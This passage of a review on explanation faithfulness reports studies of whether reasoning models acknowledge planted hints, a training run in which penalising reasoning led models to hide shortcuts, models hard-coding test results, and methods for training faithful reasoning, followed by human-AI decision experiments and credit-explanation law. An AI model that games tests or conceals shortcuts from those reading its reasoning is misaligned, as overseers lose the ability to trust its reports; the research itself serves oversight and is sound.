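Claude Sonnet 4, the single judge, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other procedure accepted any text that matched a keyword pattern, such as "professor said", and passed the rest to three other models.

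The choice between these procedures changes the results considerably. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models by the first and top by the second. For hints from a professor, the overall rates were 53.9% and 97.3% respectively. A model's written reasoning can mention that a professor favours C, present the working as independent, and reach C by a bad argument. A keyword search would count that as an acknowledgement, but the reasoning would mislead a reader about why the model chose C.

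There is no sign here that developers must accept less faithful reasoning to get a more accurate model. By the single judge's ratings, the six most accurate models acknowledged hints in 78% of cases on average, and the six least accurate in 60%. Twelve models with different training are too few to show that accuracy improves faithfulness, and the number of parameters barely predicted how often a model acknowledged hints.

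The absolute rates mean less than the comparisons. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. A reviewer who relies on written reasoning is therefore more likely to learn about rule-breaking than about a model's deference to its supposed past answers.

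Users may not see the relevant text, because reasoning models produce their reasoning and then a separate reply, and many products show mainly the reply. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in the reply in 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A developer who can read the reasoning therefore has a much better explanation than a customer who sees only the reply.

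Hint tests and alteration tests can also rank models differently. Jia, Benton and Easley compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%. But when the researchers blocked each model's access to its reasoning as it answered, Qwen's answers shifted less than the distilled model's. They regard this result as a flaw in that way of measuring how much a model needs its reasoning, and a measure based on gradients ranked the models in the same order as the hint test. Both rankings might still be correct, since mentioning a hint is different from needing the written reasoning to answer.

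### When training rewards reasoning that looks good

A developer who finds unwelcome statements in a model's reasoning may want to train them away. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident. A penalty for taking shortcuts, which are ways to get a high score without doing the task properly, also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

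Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from the safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Counting suspicious terms in the reasoning would have suggested that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, these terms stayed about as common, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

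A small calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose that passing a test earns 1 point, discussing a shortcut loses 0.5 points, an honest attempt passes 60% of the time, and a shortcut always passes.

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, openly discussed | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 |

With the penalty, an honest attempt earns more than a shortcut the model mentions in its reasoning, as the developer intended. But a shortcut the model doesn't mention earns the most, and a larger penalty doesn't change that. Google gives the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

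The same could happen with any explanation that a developer trains to look good. If a lender penalised a language model for mentioning postcodes in its reasons for refusing a loan, the model could learn to stop mentioning them while still using them in its decisions. Its explanations would become more acceptable to readers but less faithful, and measuring its accuracy wouldn't reveal the change.

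A penalty can make written reasoning misleading even if it doesn't specifically target mentions of shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training open models with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from writing very differently from how it wrote before training. The models learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described a real attempt to solve the problem. Perhaps the penalty preserved the style of the earlier, honest reasoning after the behaviour had changed.

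Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful even when the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a finding that reinforcement learning with rewards only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. Accuracy stayed the same, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the drop.

### Training for faithful reasoning

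One remedy that needs no training is to have the model split a question into subquestions and answer those first. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that corrupting this text changed the model's final answer much more often than corrupting ordinary written reasoning did, so the model relied on the text more.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) train on the reasoning and reward it for predicting the model's behaviour. One version of their method is for planted hints.

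1. Ask the model a question with a hint, and record its reasoning and answer.
2. Ask the same question without the hint, and record that answer.
3. Give a second model, the simulator, everything from step 1 and have it predict the answer from step 2.
4. If the prediction is right, count the reasoning as faithful. If not, have the first model rewrite its reasoning to state the hint's influence, and try the simulator again, up to ten times.
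5. Train the model towards the faithful texts and away from the unfaithful ones.

A model can't earn the reward by always blaming the hint, because the simulator then predicts that the answer changed even when it didn't. The simulator's prediction has to match what the model does, so this reward is harder to earn with words alone than Google's accidental penalty was to avoid.

Hase and Potts score the result as

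√( share of real influences detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared )

The hints reserved for testing changed only about 16% of one model's answers on general-knowledge questions. A simulator that never reported any influence would therefore be right about 84% of the time but score zero on this measure. Training raised the score by about 35 points for GPT-OSS-120B.

The improvement was narrow, however. When the simulator predicted answers to related questions with no planted hint, its accuracy rose by only 2 points. The training also did not carry over to hints that argue against an answer rather than for it. The model seems mostly to have learned to report one kind of influence. The method also does not stop the model from following hints. Hase and Potts include many of the model's answers to unhinted questions in the training data to keep those answers stable, so the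 aim is to change what the model reports without changing its answers.

Jia, Benton and Easley change how the model learns from the reward, but not the reward itself. Ordinary training can strengthen a direct route from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the reasoning. In their most consistent method, CoT Gradient, only the positions of the reasoning tokens contribute directly to changes in the model's weights.

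The researchers first trained a small model on arithmetic problems that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model followed wrong guesses more and more often and seldom mentioned them. With CoT Gradient, it mentioned the guess far more often and was substantially more accurate when the guess was wrong. The count of mentions is weak evidence because it includes any reasoning that contains the guessed number, as reasoning that arrives at that number usually will. In a more convincing test, the researchers changed the guess in either the prompt or the reasoning. After ordinary training, the answer depended mainly on the prompt, but with CoT Gradient it depended at least about as much on the reasoning.

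The best evidence on accuracy comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems without hints. CoT Gradient made the model's reasoning more faithful and matched ordinary training on accuracy throughout. When the researchers later added wrong hints, both versions followed them about equally often. The version with ordinary training mentioned the hints less and less as training went on, while the CoT Gradient version mentioned them in about 90% of cases by the looser of two measures.

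CoT Gradient didn't make the model behave better, though. In a third experiment, models repaired faulty code and could pass the visible tests by hard-coding the expected results. They did so under every training method, and only about 32% of solutions passed the hidden tests. After ordinary training, the models' reasoning almost never mentioned the hard-coding, whereas after CoT Gradient it often did. Such an explanation is useful because a reviewer who reads it can reject the code.

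These methods work only on computation that passes through the text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", which lets it reason outside the usual sequence of written steps. If such techniques make models more accurate, developers will again have to choose between accuracy and readable explanations.

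## Explanations for people who decide and people who are affected

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who reads it. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) lists five uses for explanations in public agencies. Developers use them to look for faults in a model, and senior officials use them to judge whether to adopt it. Caseworkers use them to decide whether to act on a particular prediction and which kind of help to offer. People affected by a decision use them to look for errors in their records and for ways to get a better result next time.

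Deciding whether to act on a prediction is especially hard. Suppose 5% of a city's homes contain lead hazards, and a model picks homes to inspect. If 30% of its picks are right, it finds hazards six times as often as random inspection, but 70% of its picks are still wrong. An inspector who could use explanations to recognise the wrong picks would do better than the model alone. Researchers have tested whether people can do this by giving them the same predictions with and without explanations.

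### Catching a model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some saw its formula, which added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two inputs or eight. The two versions' predictions matched for nearly every apartment, so differences in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

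People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so in that sense they understood it better. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input black box. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than its users on ordinary apartments.

The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high, since the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000. Although the formula showed the cause of the error, people who could see it corrected the price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to a typical American level, gave the same result.

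The likely reason is that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth experiment, but not among people who saw a red message saying the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. That warning was more useful than the formula, and a lender could give a similar one without explaining its model.

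The formula did help the researchers, who chose the odd apartment because they could see that the model overvalued bathrooms. A readable model may therefore help someone with time to study it more than someone with a case to decide. The participants were also laypeople with little at stake, and a professional who uses the model every day might learn its weaknesses.

### Whether people and models do better together

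Many earlier studies found that people made better decisions when they were given predictions with explanations, but that the model alone would have done better still. In one study of house prices, people working alone were off by $331,000 on average, people with an explained model by $232,000, and the model alone by $200,000. When the model alone does best, an explanation can raise accuracy simply by leading people to follow the model more closely.

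In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Each condition had about 100 participants. On the reviews, participants could earn an extra bonus only by being more accurate than the AI, so they could not earn it by copying the AI's answers.

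On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Highlighting the words that LIME ranked as most important gave 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations, including ones written by a person, also brought no significant gain on the other two tasks.

The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. These effects can nearly cancel out. Suppose an explanation raises agreement with right answers from 95% to 96% and with wrong answers from 40% to 45%. If the AI is right 84% of the time, people gain 0.84 × 1 = 0.84 percentage points and lose 0.16 × 5 = 0.80. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the evidence for the AI's second choice whenever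 its confidence was low, but this did not improve accuracy significantly either.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations that a language model wrote with varying degrees of persuasiveness. The explanations made people rely on the AI more but did not meaningfully improve their decisions. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. People also took longer to decide, and their decision times varied more. The paper cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations based on features or rules often add nothing beyond the prediction itself.

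Some results are more positive. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, cites earlier work in which causal explanations helped people notice that an AI was wrong. In the same work, people questioned the AI more when its visual and written explanations conflicted. Perhaps an explanation helps most when readers can check it against something, as a doctor can check an X-ray for the bone spurs that a concept model reports. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) presents the prediction and its explanation in separate stages to measure the effect of each, and concludes that different tasks need different kinds of support.

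### Whether people find readable models easier to understand

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared readable models with black boxes in two studies of 168 people each. In one, people who worked in education saw models that predicted which pupils would fail. In the other, people who worked in property saw models that predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw one readable model, either a linear formula or a decision tree, and one black box, a random forest shown with or without SHAP values. For each model, they had to predict the output for a case and name the most important input.

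The readable models as a group did not differ significantly from the black boxes on either task, but participants rated them as more confusing. Participants had particular trouble with the tree. When asked which input mattered most in the housing study, 71 of the 84 people who saw the linear formula chose the same one, while the 76 who saw the tree split 30, 24, 20 and 2 among four inputs. Many people assumed that the input at the top of the tree, or at the end of one of its branches, was the most important.

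This is good evidence that a diagram of the whole model can confuse people. It is weaker evidence that black boxes are easy to understand, because every participant also saw a list of inputs shaded by importance. Even the random forest without SHAP therefore came with an explanation that contained the answer to the second question.

Bell and colleagues suggest that black boxes may be both the most accurate models and the most explainable. In the housing study, they measured precision for the quarter of houses that tax assessors could inspect. XGBoost scored 0.85, and the best readable model, the decision tree, scored 0.78. But the participants saw the random forest, which also scored 0.78, so the study didn't test whether people could understand the more precise XGBoost model.

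### The smallest change that would alter a decision

A rejected applicant does not have to judge whether the model is right, but may want to know what would have led to approval. A counterfactual explanation answers this by describing the smallest change to the applicant's file that would reverse the decision. The software searches for a changed file x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ t

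where x is the real file, f is the risk score and t is the highest score that the lender accepts. The distance d is often

d(x, x′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / mⱼ

where mⱼ is the amount by which input j typically varies among applicants. Dividing by it makes it possible to compare a change in euros with a change in the number of credit inquiries.

Suppose a lender adds up the percentage of available credit in use, the loan amount in hundreds of euros, and 10 points for each recent inquiry. It refuses anyone who scores above 100. An applicant uses 60% of the available credit, wants €3,000 and has two inquiries, which makes 60 + 30 + 20 = 110. If the inputs typically vary by 10 percentage points, €1,000 and one inquiry, all of these changes are equally small:

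| Change to the file | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Credit use falls to 50% | 100 | 1 |
| Loan falls to €2,000 | 100 | 1 |
| One inquiry fewer | 100 | 1 |
| Credit use falls to 55% and loan to €2,500 | 100 | 1 |

Countless other mixtures of the first two changes would also work, so the formula doesn't determine which explanation the applicant gets. The result also depends on the units. If credit use typically varied by 20 points, cutting it to 50% would have a distance of only 0.5 and become the single smallest change. A lender free to set the units and break ties could choose the explanation that suits it best.

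Showing several changes and leaving out impossible ones would help. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that an applicant can reduce a debt but cannot become ten years younger. However, a list of only what applicants can change would hide some errors. For example, it would leave out inquiries because applicants cannot undo them, even though an applicant can dispute an inquiry that never happened.

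The lender can check a counterfactual by running the model on the changed file, so making the explanation faithful is easy. But people change their files through actions that may have side effects. If this applicant opened another credit card to bring credit use down to 50%, applying for the card would add a third inquiry. The new score would be 50 + 30 + 30 = 110, and the lender would refuse again.

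#### What applicants learn from different explanations

John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, asked 400 French adults to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. One group of 100 received no explanation. Another saw the points that a readable model gave to each of six inputs. The other two groups were told that a neural network had made the decision, and one received Shapley values while the other received two counterfactuals, one for the loan amount and one for the duration.

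Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether they knew how to change their application. They then answered two questions about changing the amount and the duration, and two about the effect of changing other inputs. The last two columns give the average number of right answers.

| Explanation | Felt able to change the application | Amount and duration | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
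| Points | 4.84 | 1.36 | 1.22 |
| Shapley values | 4.46 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Counterfactuals | 4.86 | 1.05 | 0.56 |

Shapley values made people feel more able to change their application but hardly improved their answers. This fits Bilodeau and colleagues' proof that these values can't reliably show what a change would do. However, the group shown Shapley values did best at saying which facts had counted for or against them.

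Counterfactuals helped participants work out how to change the amount and duration, though the explanation contained both answers. One answer was surprising, because asking for more money (€3,500) would have improved the chance of approval. On the other inputs, participants who saw counterfactuals did worse than those with no explanation. John-Mathews suspects that counterfactuals draw attention away from what they leave out, and warns that companies could use them to withhold information.

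The points gave the best results on both sets of questions about changes. The readable model was about as accurate as the neural network on the German credit data behind the experiment, so a lender with similar data could use the points system with little loss of accuracy. But the experiment covered only one imaginary refusal, and a table of points for 30 inputs would be much harder to read than one for six.

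### Choosing the reasons for a US credit notice

A US refusal notice gives less information than a points table or a counterfactual. It lists the principal reasons but not how much each one mattered or what would have led to approval. Shanklin and colleagues examine a four-step procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for choosing these reasons. The bank later applied for a patent on it.

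1. Group related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference in log-odds between the applicant and the reference among the factors.
4. Put the factors with the largest shares on the notice.

The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their procedure with a strong reference applicant, at a favourable 75th percentile on every input. Shanklin and colleagues think the law and its purposes favour a reference applicant close to the cutoff, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short of approval. The method that the CFPB accepts supports this choice, since it compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score.

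For the applicant with 110 points, the first reason on the notice depends on the reference applicant. Suppose the reference is a strong applicant who uses 20% of the available credit, wants €2,500 and has no inquiries. Our applicant has 40 more points for credit use, 5 more for the loan and 20 more for inquiries, so credit use comes first. If the reference is instead an applicant who narrowly passes with 58% credit use, a €3,000 loan and one inquiry, the differences are 2, 0 and 10, so inquiries come first.

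The law gives less guidance on how to divide joint effects, such as the one in Shanklin and colleagues' example of the misreported credit-use figure, and they leave that choice open.

Faithfulness also matters for discouraging discrimination. Congress introduced these notices in 1976 partly because it expected lenders who must explain their decisions to discriminate less. This works only if the stated reasons are the real ones. A lender free to choose any plausible reason could refuse someone because of race and cite a short credit history.

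### What the law requires

The main duties to explain automated decisions differ in when they apply and in what a person must receive.

| Law | When it applies | What the person must receive |
|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | A lender refuses credit or makes certain unfavourable changes to it | The specific principal reasons |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects rests solely on automated processing | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and a chance to contest the decision before a human |
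| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision with significant adverse effects, and no other law gives the same right | A clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| French Digital Republic Act | A public body uses an algorithm in a decision about an individual, who asks for an explanation | The data used, the algorithm's contribution, and its parameters and any weights as applied to that person |

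According to Shanklin and colleagues, a final rule of April 2026 amended the same regulation but kept the US notice requirement and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. The rule removed the effects test, under which a lending practice could be unlawful for its discriminatory effects even if the lender did not intend them.

In the EU, lawyers have long argued over how much explanation the GDPR requires. The regulation mentions a right to an explanation of an individual decision only in a non-binding recital. The court ruling about the Austrian phone contract made the duty more concrete by requiring companies to explain which personal data they used and how.

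None of these laws requires a readable model, although the French one comes close. A public body using an additive model could report the contributions the model added up for the person concerned, while one using XGBoost would need an explanation tool.

The GDPR also relies on human intervention as a safeguard. The experiments give some reason for caution about this, because people often follow wrong advice and explanations can make them more likely to. The third apartment experiment suggests that a reviewer may be a better safeguard if they form an opinion before seeing the model's answer.

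### How finance professionals rank accuracy and explainability

Explainability is only one of several things companies care about. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 people who worked with AI at banks, technology vendors and consultancies. They asked each person to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance with rules, cost and speed, and to justify their ranking. Because the sample was small and not random, they report the interviewees' arguments but not totals for the rankings.

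Most participants thought a system had to be accurate and compliant before its other merits were worth considering. Some ranked accuracy or compliance low because they took it for granted. Once a system met both conditions, how easy it was to understand determined whether people would adopt it. Cost and speed mattered mainly as practical limits, though staff with deadlines would not wait an hour for an answer.

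Compliance still often includes explainability. A consultant who certifies AI systems said that a financial system without it would not get approval. Two managers at one bank said that European supervisors do not allow neural networks or complex boosted models in decision-making. If that is true, a European bank cannot use XGBoost for more accurate decisions, even if it adds SHAP to explain them.

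Banks in countries with lighter rules have more freedom. One participant described a bank in Asia that used a black-box model and unconventional data, such as how often customers logged in to its app, to choose which customers to pre-approve for credit cards. The number of cardholders grew by 40%. But business colleagues could not understand the SHAP plots because they were used to regression coefficients. The participant had to translate the plots by hand, sorting the effects into "linear", "inverse" and "complex".

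Evite and colleagues acknowledge that most of their participants worked for European institutions, where strict rules may make explainability seem more important. The interviews also show what people say they value, which may differ from what their companies do when a more accurate model becomes available.

Some participants now use language models to turn Shapley values into ordinary prose. One warned that the explanation may have little to do with the actual input, and said that someone must keep checking it by hand. The extra step is another source of error, and the 2026 experiment with persuasive explanations suggests that fluent prose could make staff more willing to accept a wrong prediction.
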